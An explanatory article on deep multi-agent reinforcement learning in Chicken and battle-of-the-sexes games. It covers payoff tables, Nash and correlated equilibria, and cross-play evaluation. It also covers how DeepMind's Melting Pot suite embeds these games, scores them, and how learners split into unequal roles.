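# Deep multi-agent reinforcement learning in Chicken and battle-of-the-sexes games

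## What are Chicken and battle-of-the-sexes games?

Chicken and battle of the sexes are two-player games from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others choose. In both games, the players gain by coordinating but disagree about who should get the larger share of the gain. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long used them as models of bargaining, animal contests and brinkmanship between states. More recently, researchers have trained deep reinforcement learning agents to play them. These agents are neural network programs that learn a strategy by trial and error from a numerical score. Nobody tells them who should give way, so they learn any division of the gain that they reach.

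### The two payoff tables

Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can yield or go straight. Going straight is best if the other driver yields, but if both go straight they crash, which is worst for both. In each cell of the table, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| Chicken | Player 2 yields | Player 2 goes straight |
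|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced battle of the sexes in 1957 with a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Many authors now call it Bach or Stravinsky, after the two concerts the players choose between. Player 1 prefers Bach, player 2 prefers Stravinsky, and both get a payoff of zero if they go to different concerts.

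| Battle of the sexes | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

These are the reference payoffs. Published experiments use different payoffs with the same general structure, and Melting Pot, a suite of test environments from DeepMind, also has its own payoffs.

Versions of Chicken can be compared using four payoffs: R for mutual yielding, S for yielding alone, T for going straight alone, and P for a crash. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) defines Chicken by the ordering T > R > S > P, which the reference payoffs satisfy (5 > 3 > 2 > 0). The paper uses the biologists' labels "hawk" for going straight and "dove" for yielding. A game with this ordering is also called Snowdrift, for instance in *Bottom-Up Reputation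 Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### How they differ from better-known games

Researchers have used the Prisoner's Dilemma to study cooperation for decades. Each player can cooperate or defect. A player gets R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S, so defecting pays more whatever the other player does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Chicken, where defecting means driving straight and cooperating means swerving, the order is T > R > S > P. Swerving is now better than driving straight against someone who drives straight, and the best reply is always the opposite of what the other player does. In the Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S), the best reply is to copy the other player. Two hunters can bring down a stag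 together, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, so each cooperates only if confident that the other will.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) sort these games by the players' motives for defecting in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. "Greed" is the temptation to exploit a cooperator (T > R), and "fear" is the worry about being exploited (P > S). Greed alone gives Chicken, fear alone gives the Stag Hunt, and both together give the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies this scheme to games in which the two players have different payoffs.

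Battle of the sexes does not fit the scheme, since neither concert counts as cooperating or defecting. It most resembles pure coordination, where the players want to make the same choice and do not care which. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ten identical levers. Two strangers each pull one, and both earn a point if they pull the same lever. With no way to agree beforehand, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. Unlike in battle of the sexes, neither player has any reason to hold out for a particular option.

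The table below compares the games, using the reference payoffs for Chicken and battle of the sexes and published examples for the others. "Options differ" means that player 1 takes the first option (cooperate, yield or Bach) and player 2 takes the second.

| Game | Both take first option | Options differ | Both take second option | Stable outcomes | How the players rank them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
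| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | Both defect | Only one exists |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | Both cooperate; both defect | Same order |
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Either match | Indifferent |
| Battle of the sexes | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | Either match | Opposite orders |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 2, 5 | 0, 0 | One yields, the other goes straight | Opposite orders |

### Nash equilibrium and efficiency

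The stable outcomes in the table are Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, motivates the idea as a steady state. If people play a game many times against changing opponents and everyone's behaviour settles down, each must be doing the best they can given what the others do.

In Chicken, if both players yield, either can earn 5 instead of 3 by switching to going straight. If both go straight, either can earn 2 instead of 0 by yielding. If exactly one yields, switching would drop the yielder from 2 to 0 and the other player from 5 to 3. So two of the four outcomes are equilibria, one favouring each player. The two matches in battle of the sexes are also equilibria, because neither player gains by switching alone.

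An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Both matching outcomes in battle of the sexes are efficient. In Chicken, every outcome except the crash is efficient, so efficiency doesn't determine who should yield.

### What happens if the players randomise

Both games also have a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. As Osborne explains, a player who randomises must expect the same payoff from each action, or else would pick the better one. This condition determines the probabilities.

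In Chicken, let p be the probability that the other player goes straight. Yielding earns an expected 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p, and going straight earns 5(1 − p) = 5 − 5p. These are equal at p = 1/2, so in the mixed equilibrium each player goes straight half the time. They crash in 25% of plays and earn 2.5 each on average. When exactly one yields, the two players average 3.5.

The same calculation with letters gives the general formula. Setting R(1 − p) + Sp equal to T(1 − p) + Pp and solving for p yields

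p = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

T − R is the gain from going straight against a yielder, and S − P is the loss avoided by yielding to someone who goes straight. Oddly, the formula implies that players in the mixed equilibrium are better off when crashes are worse. If the crash payoff falls from 0 to −10 and nothing else changes, each player goes straight with probability 1/7, crashes drop from 25% of plays to about 2%, and the average payoff rises from 2.5 to about 2.86. The theory doesn't guarantee that learning agents will respond this way, so the question has to be tested empirically.

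In battle of the sexes, player 1 is indifferent when player 2 picks Bach with probability 2/5, because 3 × 2/5 equals 2 × 3/5. By the same reasoning, player 2 is indifferent when player 1 picks Stravinsky with probability 2/5. Each therefore plays its own favourite with probability 3/5. They match in 48% of plays and earn 1.2 each on average. In 36% of plays they fail to match because both choose their own favourite, and in the remaining 16% because each chooses the other's.

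Randomising lowers the players' combined payoff a good deal in both games, but its effect on the player who does worse under a convention (a stable pattern of play that picks one of the possible equilibria) differs. In battle of the sexes, that player earns 2 under either convention and 1.2 in the mixed equilibrium, so even the disadvantaged player prefers a convention. In Chicken, a player who always yields earns 2, less than the 2.5 from the mixed equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is better for the yielder under any Chicken payoffs, because it gives an average of R and S, while the yielder gets only S, which is smaller than R. The yielder would therefore gain if both players went back to randomising, but cannot make that happen alone.

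Players also may not stay at a mixed equilibrium. Osborne notes that a player who is indifferent between two actions has no reason to choose them in the equilibrium proportions, since any other proportions do equally well if the opponent's strategy stays the same.

### A shared coin

Players using mixed strategies randomise privately. They can do better if they both see the same random event. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a chance device that suggests an action to each player. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey.

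The simplest device is a fair coin that both players watch. In battle of the sexes, heads can mean Bach and tails Stravinsky. The players then always match, and each earns 2.5 on average, about twice the average payoff in the mixed equilibrium. In Chicken, heads can mean that player 1 yields and tails that player 2 does. Each then earns 3.5 on average, and nobody crashes. Neither player gains by deviating after seeing the coin, since the one who should yield would crash by going straight, and the one who should go straight would lose 2 by yielding. In repeated play, taking turns can replace the coin.

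A device can also tell each player only its own move. In Aumann's version of Chicken, each player gets 6 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3. A player told to go straight knows that the other will yield, so it obeys and gets 7 rather than 6. A player told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or go straight. It also obeys, because yielding gives 4 on average and going straight gives 3.5. Each player averages 5 overall, compared with 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium and 4.5 if a coin flip decides who yields.

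With the reference payoffs, no device can give the two players a larger combined payoff than the plain coin, because no cell totals more than the 7 points they get when only one player yields. In other versions of Chicken, the total is larger when both yield. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if it meets this condition, 2R > T + S. Their own Chicken table does (6 against 5), as does Aumann's (12 against 9), but the reference payoffs (6 against 7) and the payoffs that Rachum and colleagues give their agents (0 against 3) do not.

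| Version of Chicken | R, S, T, P | Chance of going straight | Crashes | Mixed equilibrium, each | Fair coin, each | Mutual yielding, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3, 2, 5, 0 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Leibo and colleagues | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 50% | 25% | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Aumann | 6, 2, 7, 0 | 33% | 11% | 4.67 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Rachum and colleagues | 0, −2, 5, −10 | 38% | 15% | −0.77 | 1.5 | 0 |

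The difference matters for judging what agents learn. Suppose two agents settle into fixed roles, one always going straight and the other always yielding. Under Leibo and colleagues' payoffs, the agents' combined payoff is one point lower than if both yielded. Under the reference payoffs, it is the largest possible, and the only remaining objection is to how it is divided.

### Bargaining problems

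Chicken and battle of the sexes are both bargaining problems, which Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) define in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* as games with several efficient equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. Both players want to reach one of these equilibria, but each prefers a different one. Pure coordination games are not bargaining problems because the players do not care which equilibrium they reach, and neither is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because its only equilibrium is inefficient.

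They then divide bargaining problems into symmetric and asymmetric ones. A two-player game is symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs (a, b) that the players can reach, they can also reach (b, a). Both reference games are symmetric: one has payoffs (2, 5) and (5, 2), and the other has (3, 2) and (2, 3). An asymmetric battle of the sexes might give payoffs of 4 and 1 for Bach but 2 and 2 for Stravinsky. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average of 3 to one player and 1.5 to the other. This is no longer obviously the fair arrangement, because different welfare functions (rules for ranking outcomes for the group) lead to different answers.

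Stastny and colleagues regard symmetric bargaining problems as the easier kind. Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium that treats the players alike, which is a natural one for them to choose, and a shared fair coin makes an efficient one possible. The argument is sound but depends heavily on the coin. Without one, the only equilibrium that treats the players alike in either reference game is the mixed one, in which players sometimes crash in Chicken or fail to meet in battle of the sexes. Even players who can see the same coin have to agree on what heads means, which is a small pure coordination problem, and two agents that have never met cannot assume they agree.

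### How agents learn to play

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. In a single round of Chicken, the reward is the agent's own number in the payoff table, and the policy can be just the probability of going straight. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with several layers computes the policy or the estimates used to derive it.

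Many experiments replace the payoff table with a small simulated world where agents move around a grid for hundreds of steps. No single move amounts to yielding or going straight, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy. They train agents under varied conditions and sort the resulting policies by a visible behaviour, such as how often an agent fires a beam that temporarily removes its rival. They then pair the policies and average each side's rewards to get R, S, T and P. The order of these four values shows which matrix game the simulated world resembles.

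Most agents in this literature are independent learners, meaning that each updates its own policy from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, each agent has a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random. It then moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Such an agent treats Chicken as a choice between an action worth 3 − p and one worth 5 − 5p, and has no model of how the other agent's learning changes p.

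Self-play evaluation tests agents with the partners they trained with. (Self-play can also mean a way of training, in which one learner controls both players.) Cross-play evaluation tests agents with partners from a separate training run. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. If runs A and B each produce a player 1 and a player 2, the cross-play score is the average of the scores for A's player 1 with B's player 2 and B's player 1 with A's player 2. The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score, and a large gap means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training. The formula assumes that both agents share one reward. In Chicken and battle of the sexes the players' rewards differ, so researchers have to average them or report each player's separately.

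Agents can score much lower with partners from another training run than with their own. For example, in run A of Chicken, player 1 learned to go straight and player 2 learned to yield, while in run B they learned the reverse. Each run averages 3.5 per player in self-play. Swapping partners between the runs lowers the average to 1.5, because one new pair crashes and both agents yield in the other. In battle of the sexes, the same swap lowers the average from 2.5 to 0, because the agents in each new pair never choose the same option.

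If separate runs settle on the two conventions equally often, about half of all cross-play pairings will agree. The average payoff in Chicken is then 2.5, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. The two match because, as Osborne explains, a mixed equilibrium also describes a population in which each individual always takes the same action but different individuals take different actions. In battle of the sexes, the average is 1.25, close to the mixed equilibrium's 1.2. Agents that coordinate perfectly with their training partners can therefore do only about as well, when paired across runs, as players who randomize independently.

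The gap also appears outside small matrix games. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the same method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. They did badly together because they had learned incompatible codes for their hints. Their interests didn't conflict, since all players in Hanabi share one score.

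Researchers usually produce the "strangers" for cross-play by running the same program again with a different random seed, which takes less work than having a second team build an agent. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut makes coordination look easier than it is. They built 22 variants of one training method, changing details such as the network design and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one, so the shortcut made little difference in this test. The test covered only one cooperative benchmark and one method designed for playing with strangers, and its agents had no conflicting preferences about which convention to use.

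## How does Melting Pot embed these games, and what do its scores show?

DeepMind's Melting Pot suite, first released in 2021, tests how agents play with unfamiliar partners. Its designers trained bots to behave in particular ways, such as always going straight in Chicken, and researchers pair them with agents that have never met them. Rerunning a learning program with a new random seed also produces unfamiliar partners, but researchers can't control how those partners play. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an expanded version with over 50 games and over 250 tests. The games include Chicken and battle of the sexes, the latter under the name Bach or Stravinsky. In both, agents must walk around a small video-game world and gather objects before they play a round.

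### Substrates and scenarios

Melting Pot uses the term "substrate" for a game's map, objects and rules, without the bots that serve as test partners. Researchers may train agents in a substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but not with those bots.

A scenario is a substrate plus a particular group of bots. The agents under test take the remaining places and play without further training, although an agent with memory can still react to earlier events in the episode. If the tested agents outnumber the bots, the scenario is in "resident mode" and mainly tests whether the agents' way of playing survives the presence of a few visiting bots. If the bots outnumber the tested agents, it is in "visitor mode", which often tests whether the agents can recognise the bots' convention and adapt to it.

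The main score is the total reward each tested agent collects in an episode, averaged over those agents. It doesn't include the bots' rewards.

### From payoff table to map

In the Chicken substrate, red resources stand for going straight and green ones for yielding. Each agent starts with one of each and picks up more as it moves around. It can see its own inventory but not anyone else's. Its view covers nine grid rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, so it can watch what a nearby player is gathering.

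When one player hits another with an "interaction beam", the program settles a round of Chicken between them. It treats the share of each resource in a player's inventory as the probability of the matching move. It does not then draw a move at random, but pays both players the expected payoff directly. Let x be the red share of player 1's inventory and y the red share of player 2's. Player 1 receives

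3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y + 5x(1 − y) + 0xy = 3 + 2x − y − 4xy.

Melting Pot's payoffs for Chicken are 3, 2, 5 and 0, the same as the reference payoffs. If both players' inventories are half red and half green, each of the four outcomes has a weight of 1/4, and each player receives exactly (3 + 2 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.5 every time. Two players in the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game also earn 2.5 on average, but their payoffs vary from round to round and fall to 0 when they crash.

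Both players then leave the map and return with their starting inventories after 5 steps in the two-player version, called "repeated", or 50 steps in the eight-player version, called "arena". An episode runs for at least 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of ending after each further 100, so the average length is about 2,000 steps. In the two-player version, trained agents usually interact more than 50 times per episode. In the arena, each interaction still involves only two players, but agents can choose whom to approach.

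Unlike the payoff table, the map also lets players move one after the other. By the formula, extra red changes a player's payoff at a rate of 2 − 4y, so a player gains by gathering red if the partner's inventory is less than half red, and green if it is more than half. An agent that gathers red early therefore makes green the partner's best reply. This resembles a driver in the original dare who visibly locks the steering wheel, and it only works if the other player is watching.

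Firing at a partner who has gathered nothing brings no such advantage. That partner's inventory is evenly split, so the formula gives the attacker 2.5 whatever the attacker has gathered. But the partner gets only 1.43 if the attacker has picked up five red resources.

### Crashes become a matter of degree

In the ordinary game, two players either crash or do not, but in Melting Pot all four outcomes contribute to the payoff, and the crash has a weight of x times y. The table gives examples calculated from the rules above.

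| Player 1 has picked up | Player 2 has picked up | Red shares | Payoffs | Weight on the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 50%, 50% | 2.50, 2.50 | 25% |
| Five green | Five green | 14%, 14% | 3.06, 3.06 | 2% |
| Five red | Five green | 86%, 14% | 4.08, 1.94 | 12% |
| One red | One red | 67%, 67% | 1.89, 1.89 | 44% |
| Five red | Five red | 86%, 86% | 0.92, 0.92 | 73% |

Every inventory starts with one resource of each kind, so no player can play a pure strategy. If two players each gather five red resources, they each earn 0.92 rather than the 0 they would get from a full crash. Even a pair with perfectly complementary roles puts some weight on the crash.

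To count crashes, one therefore has to define them. A good measure is the average of x times y over all interactions. It equals the crash rate that would result if the players drew their moves at random from their inventories, so one can compare it with the mixed equilibrium's crash rate of 25%. It is better than counting a crash whenever both inventories are mostly red, because that rule treats the last two rows of the table alike, although their payoffs differ by a factor of two.

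Rewards alone don't reliably indicate whether players crashed. In the table, a player who avoids most of a crash by yielding to a committed opponent gets 1.94, while a player who picks up one red resource and has a mild crash with someone who did the same gets 1.89.

An episode's total score also mixes the quality of an agent's choices with the speed of its play, because gathering resources takes time. An agent that fires early earns less per interaction but can fit in more of them. Against a bot with five red resources, an agent gets 1.94 if it has gathered five green ones and 1.43 if it has gathered nothing. Thirty interactions at the higher reward bring in about 58 points, and 45 at the lower reward bring in about 64.

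### Roles in Bach or Stravinsky

Bach or Stravinsky uses the same mechanic, with resources for the two concerts, and again has the reference payoffs. Half the players have blue avatars and are "Bach fans", who earn 3 for a match on Bach and 2 for a match on Stravinsky. The other half have orange avatars and are "Stravinsky fans", with these payoffs reversed. The beam has no effect between two players with the same role, so each round is between players with opposite preferences.

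If both inventories are half and half, each player gets (3 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1.25. If each player has picked up five resources of its own favourite kind, both get 0.61 instead of the zero they would get in the ordinary game, so miscoordination is a matter of degree here too. If both have picked up five Bach resources, the player who prefers Bach gets 2.24 and the other gets 1.53.

Agapiou and colleagues call this game asymmetric because the players have different roles and payoff matrices. It is still a symmetric bargaining problem in Stastny and colleagues' terms, and the payoffs favour neither group of fans.

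The visible roles give agents a basis for a convention. A Bach fan always plays as a Bach fan, so it can learn a fixed habit of either giving way to the other side or insisting on Bach. In Chicken all agents have the same role, so any division into those who yield and those who go straight has to come from their own behaviour.

### The test partners

Melting Pot 2.0 has 17 scenarios for Chicken, seven in the arena and ten in the two-player version. The last column below gives the play that earns the tested agents the most, according to Agapiou and colleagues.

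| What the bots do in Chicken | Arena scenarios | Two-player scenarios | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | Seven bots and one tested agent; three bots and five tested agents | One bot | Going straight |
| Always go straight | Three bots and five tested agents | One bot | Yielding |
| Some always yield, others always go straight | Five bots and three tested agents | One bot of unknown type | The opposite of the partner's move |
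| Yield until a partner goes straight once, then always go straight | Seven bots and one tested agent | One bot | Yielding |
| The same, but only after the second offence | Seven bots and one tested agent | One bot | Mostly yielding; in the arena, also exploiting each bot once |
| The same, with a tolerance that varies from one bot to the next | Seven bots and one tested agent | None | Exploiting each bot within its tolerance, then yielding |
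| Yield at first, later go straight | None | One bot | Going straight at first, later yielding |
| Tit-for-tat: copy the partner's last move | None | One reliable bot; one that sometimes goes straight unprompted | Alternating |
| Go straight until punished, then play tit-for-tat | None | One reliable bot; one that sometimes goes straight unprompted | Going straight as punishment, then alternating |

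No fixed role does well against every bot on this list. An agent that always goes straight does very well against the bots that yield but crashes into the others. An agent that always yields avoids those crashes but misses the higher payoff it could get by going straight against a yielding bot.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues recommend steady cooperation against a tit-for-tat partner. In Chicken, an agent scores higher by taking turns with the tit-for-tat bot. If it goes straight while the bot yields, then yields while the bot goes straight in return, it averages 3.5 per round, compared with 3 if both always yield.

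The last row of the table shows that crashing can also raise an agent's total payoff. The bot goes straight until the agent does the same, and only then starts taking turns. An agent that always yields avoids nearly all crashes but earns about 2 per round, while one that accepts some early crashes can earn about 3.5 per round afterwards. A low crash rate in this scenario therefore suggests that the agent is earning less than it could.

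Bach or Stravinsky has seven arena scenarios and eight two-player ones.

| What the bots do in Bach or Stravinsky | Arena scenarios | Two-player scenarios | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the tested agent's favourite | Seven bots and one Bach fan | Two, one for each kind of fan | Picking the favourite |
| Always pick the other concert | Seven bots and one Bach fan | Two, one for each kind of fan | Giving in |
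| Copy the tested agent's last choice, with some errors | None | Two, one for each kind of fan | Picking the favourite |
| Switch between the concerts at regular intervals | Two, with seven bots that switch after every two rounds | Two, with a bot that switches after every round or every three | Switching along with the bots |
| Pick one concert as a minority in a group of tested agents | Three, with one bot, three Bach pickers or three Stravinsky pickers | None | Keeping to the group's own convention |

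An agent facing the copying bot could share by alternating, but it scores most by claiming its favourite concert every time. Claiming the larger share every time also scores most against Chicken bots that always yield. When a single agent meets bots, Melting Pot rewards it for leaving them a larger share only if they insist on one or retaliate. These scores are therefore a reasonable measure of how well an agent looks after its own interests, but a poor measure of whether it would divide the gain fairly with a partner that does not resist.

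### What the average leaves out

When several tested agents play together, the score is the same for very different divisions among them. In Bach or Stravinsky, they average 2.5 per round whether they always choose Bach, always choose Stravinsky or take turns. In Chicken, a pair averages 3.5 whether one player always yields or the two alternate. (These sums use the pure payoffs; the starting inventory shrinks all of them a little.)

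A lower average also doesn't show what went wrong. Two Chicken players average 3 if both yield in every round. They also average 3 if they keep fixed roles, with one earning 5 and the other 2, but crash every seventh round (3.5 × 6/7 = 3). The first pair is too cautious and the second is sometimes too aggressive, so they need opposite corrections.

Agapiou and colleagues chose the tested agents' average return as their primary measure because it is easy to interpret and works across the whole suite. The combined reward of all players, for example, would always be zero in purely competitive games. For the same tests, they also suggest measuring the bots' average return, which shows whether the tested agents harm those around them, and the inequality of the bots' returns. They ask whether agents will learn "an equitable distribution of returns" or whether "the winner" will take all. But their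 inequality measure covers only the bots, so anyone studying how the tested agents divide the gain among themselves has to calculate that separately.

Agapiou and colleagues convert each return into a score between 0 for the worst agent and 1 for the best, so that they can compare games with different reward scales. The worst is often an agent that picks actions at random, and the best is often an "exploiter", a selfish agent that they trained directly on the test scenario for a billion steps. In some scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which makes those scores hard to interpret, but their list of these scenarios includes none from Chicken or Bach or Stravinsky.

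The conversion creates a different problem for Chicken, where a score of 1 can require opposite behaviour in different scenarios. The exploiter, which sets the standard for that score, goes straight against bots that always yield and yields against bots that always go straight. If these scores are averaged, an agent that always goes straight, one that always yields and one that adapts clumsily to its partner can all end up in the middle of the scale.

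### The baseline agents

Agapiou and colleagues tested three learning methods. The Actor-Critic Baseline (ACB) is a standard method that trains a policy alongside an estimate of expected reward, and strengthens actions that turn out better than expected. V-MPO is another general-purpose method with a different learning rule, which they ran on the same kind of network. OPRE was built for games with other players. It switches between 16 learned sub-strategies, and during training its reward estimates also use what the other players see. All three take raw pixels as input and have a memory, so they can in principle recognise a partner's habits during an episode.

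The team also trained "prosocial" variants, in which the players share rewards and so maximise the group's average reward. They ran each method three times per substrate and trained every agent for a billion steps.

In the two-player version of Chicken, each run trained five agents and drew two of them for each episode. In Bach or Stravinsky, each run trained two agents that prefer Bach and two that prefer Stravinsky. Training with several partners discourages agents from learning conventions that work only with one of them. At test time the program draws each tested player independently from the trained group, so it may pick the same agent more than once.

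Because agents are drawn independently, a group whose members specialise can score poorly in Chicken. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that the protocol is meant to penalise such groups, because the trained agents should be generalists. Suppose half of a group always goes straight and the other half always yields. Against bots that yield, the two halves earn 5 and 3 respectively, an average of 4 when 5 is possible. Against bots that go straight, they earn 0 and 2, an average of 1 when 2 is possible. The group would get a mediocre score even if its members had divided the roles efficiently among themselves.

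The published results give limited information about these two games. Agapiou and colleagues plot average scores for each substrate and learning curves for each scenario, all based on reward. ACB scored highest across the whole suite, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. The prosocial variants did worse overall but best in several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The written summary singles out neither Chicken nor Bach or Stravinsky.

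The Melting Pot paper names the groups of games in which agents scored close to random with new partners, and neither Chicken nor Bach or Stravinsky is in those groups. In most of the remaining games, the agents did better than random but had plenty of room to improve. At most, this suggests that ordinary learners probably picked up something useful in the two games without mastering them. The paper warns that the methods were not each tuned carefully and that the scores are only a rough guide to what standard methods achieve. With three runs per method, the data would also support only weak conclusions about how often separate runs settle on the same convention.

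### What the 2021 version found

The first version of Melting Pot used the same payoffs for both games but different rules for what happened after an interaction. In Chicken, the player with the smaller reward left the map for 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode, while the other stayed and kept its inventory. If the rewards were equal, the player hit by the beam left.

Under these rules, a player who yielded to someone who went straight received 2 points and then lost up to a fifth of the episode. Someone who fired the beam in an even crash received nothing but could carry on playing. Yielding therefore carried a penalty that is not in the payoff table, and the game as a whole may not have had the structure of Chicken. The later version removes both players for the same time and resets both inventories, so its incentives are closer to those of the table. The 2021 scores are therefore not a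 baseline for the current substrates.

The fixed length of the episodes mattered too. One scenario paired agents with bots that yielded until another player went straight against them, after which the bots went straight for the rest of the episode. In 2021 the designers noted that the best plan was probably to yield until shortly before the end and then go straight, too late for the bots to retaliate. The later version ends episodes at a random time, which makes that plan much harder to carry out.

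The 2021 suite also included a "universalization" test, in which all the players are copies of one agent. In Chicken, an agent that always yields gets 3 per round against its copies, and one that always goes straight gets 0, so Leibo and colleagues expected yielding agents to do fairly well and aggressive ones to do exceptionally badly. In Bach or Stravinsky, the designers intended the test to expose agents that had become too stubborn.

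In the 2021 results for Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of OPRE and A3C (an earlier form of ACB) did about as well as the selfish versions with their training partners, but their scores with the bots were closer to random. Leibo and colleagues reported the same pattern in the Stag Hunt and attributed both results to prosocial agents learning only to cooperate, which lets defectors exploit them.

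This explanation suits the Stag Hunt better. In Bach or Stravinsky, each bot always picked Bach or always picked Stravinsky, and an agent did best by matching it, so there was no defector to guard against. Sharing rewards also removes the conflict, since either match gives the pair 5 points in total, so the prosocial agents were in effect playing a pure coordination game. They may have settled on one convention in training and failed to adapt to bots that used another. The published scores fit either explanation, and a record of the agents' choices against each kind of bot would help decide between them.

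The 2021 paper also measured equality among the bots in Chicken. Its measure is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

Q = 1 − (sum of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2m × sum of all rᵢ).

Here m is the number of bots and rᵢ is the return of bot i, with negative returns counted as zero. Q is 1 when the returns are equal. If two bots earn 5 and 2, the differences add up to 6 because each pair counts twice, and Q is 1 − 6/28, or about 0.79.

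When the tested agents were prosocial, the bots in Chicken earned far more on average, but their returns were slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that prosocial agents yielded more often, and that some bots found a prosocial agent to exploit while others did not. A group's average and its distribution therefore need separate reporting. The equality measure, Q, is uninformative in the later two-player versions because it is always 1 when there is only one bot, even if the tested agent has taken nearly everything.

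### A 2025 comparison on Chicken

Researchers still use these substrates to test new methods. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, trained an agent to adapt to unfamiliar teammates and opponents. Their method, MRDG, stores what other players did in past situations. When the agent faces a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored ones, and a second network uses the result to adjust part of the agent's policy.

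One study compared MRDG with three earlier methods in six Melting Pot games, including Chicken with the usual payoffs. RPM trains agents against a stored collection of policies with different levels of skill. CSP sorts new partners into types and picks a response for each type, and ODITS infers a hidden description of its partners' behavior. The researchers trained each method for 500 million frames with four random seeds. In Chicken, MRDG earned an average reward of 34, with a standard deviation of 7, compared with 27 ± 5 for RPM, 26 ± 3 for CSP and 20 ± 8 for ODITS.

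The lead over ODITS is fairly clear, but the 7-point lead over RPM is not, since it is only about 1.6 times its standard error with four seeds each. In the paper's main text, the agents train on all six substrates, but in the appendix they train on five and are tested on the sixth. It is therefore unclear whether they had played Chicken before being tested on it, which matters a good deal for a claim about generalisation.

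Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to mutual yielding. They argue that the other methods generally converged on cooperation, while MRDG learned to yield or go straight depending on its partner. Whether this explains the gap depends on whose rewards the scores include. If they are averages over all the players in an interaction, mutual yielding gives 3 per round and a perfect division of roles gives 3.5, so too much yielding lowers the score by at most 14%. But RPM scored 21% less than MRDG, CSP 24% less and ODITS 41% less. Something else, such as crashes or fewer interactions, would have to explain the rest.

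If the scores are the learner's own reward, the explanation is more plausible. Among partners that yield, an agent earns 5 per round by going straight and 3 by yielding. Earning 40% less is enough to account for almost the entire gap for all three methods. But MRDG's advantage would then come largely from taking more from partners that give way, and its higher score would be weak evidence that it coordinates better. It is unclear which reading is right, because the paper defines its objective as the team's reward, while Melting Pot's standard score is the tested agents' own return.

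Both calculations also assume that every agent interacted equally often. A total of 34 could come from about seven rounds at 5 points or from 17 rounds at 2 points. Telling these apart would require recording each player's reward and both inventories at every interaction. This should not be hard, since a Melting Pot substrate already emits a signal whenever two players interact.

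## Why do identical learners settle into unequal roles in Chicken?

Calculations show that when two learners play the plain payoff table and each learns from its own reward, one ends up always going straight and the other always yielding, even if they start out almost alike and use the same learning rule. Experiments with neural networks have produced the same split in pairs and in groups of six. Melting Pot's average scores do not show which agents yielded and which went straight.

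### How two learners drift apart

Let p be the chance that player 1 yields and q the chance that player 2 yields. (The earlier mixed-equilibrium calculation used p for the chance of going straight.) With the reference payoffs, yielding earns player 1 an expected 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, and going straight earns 5q. The difference is 2 − 4q, so player 1 does better by yielding if player 2 yields less than half the time, and by going straight if player 2 yields more than half the time.

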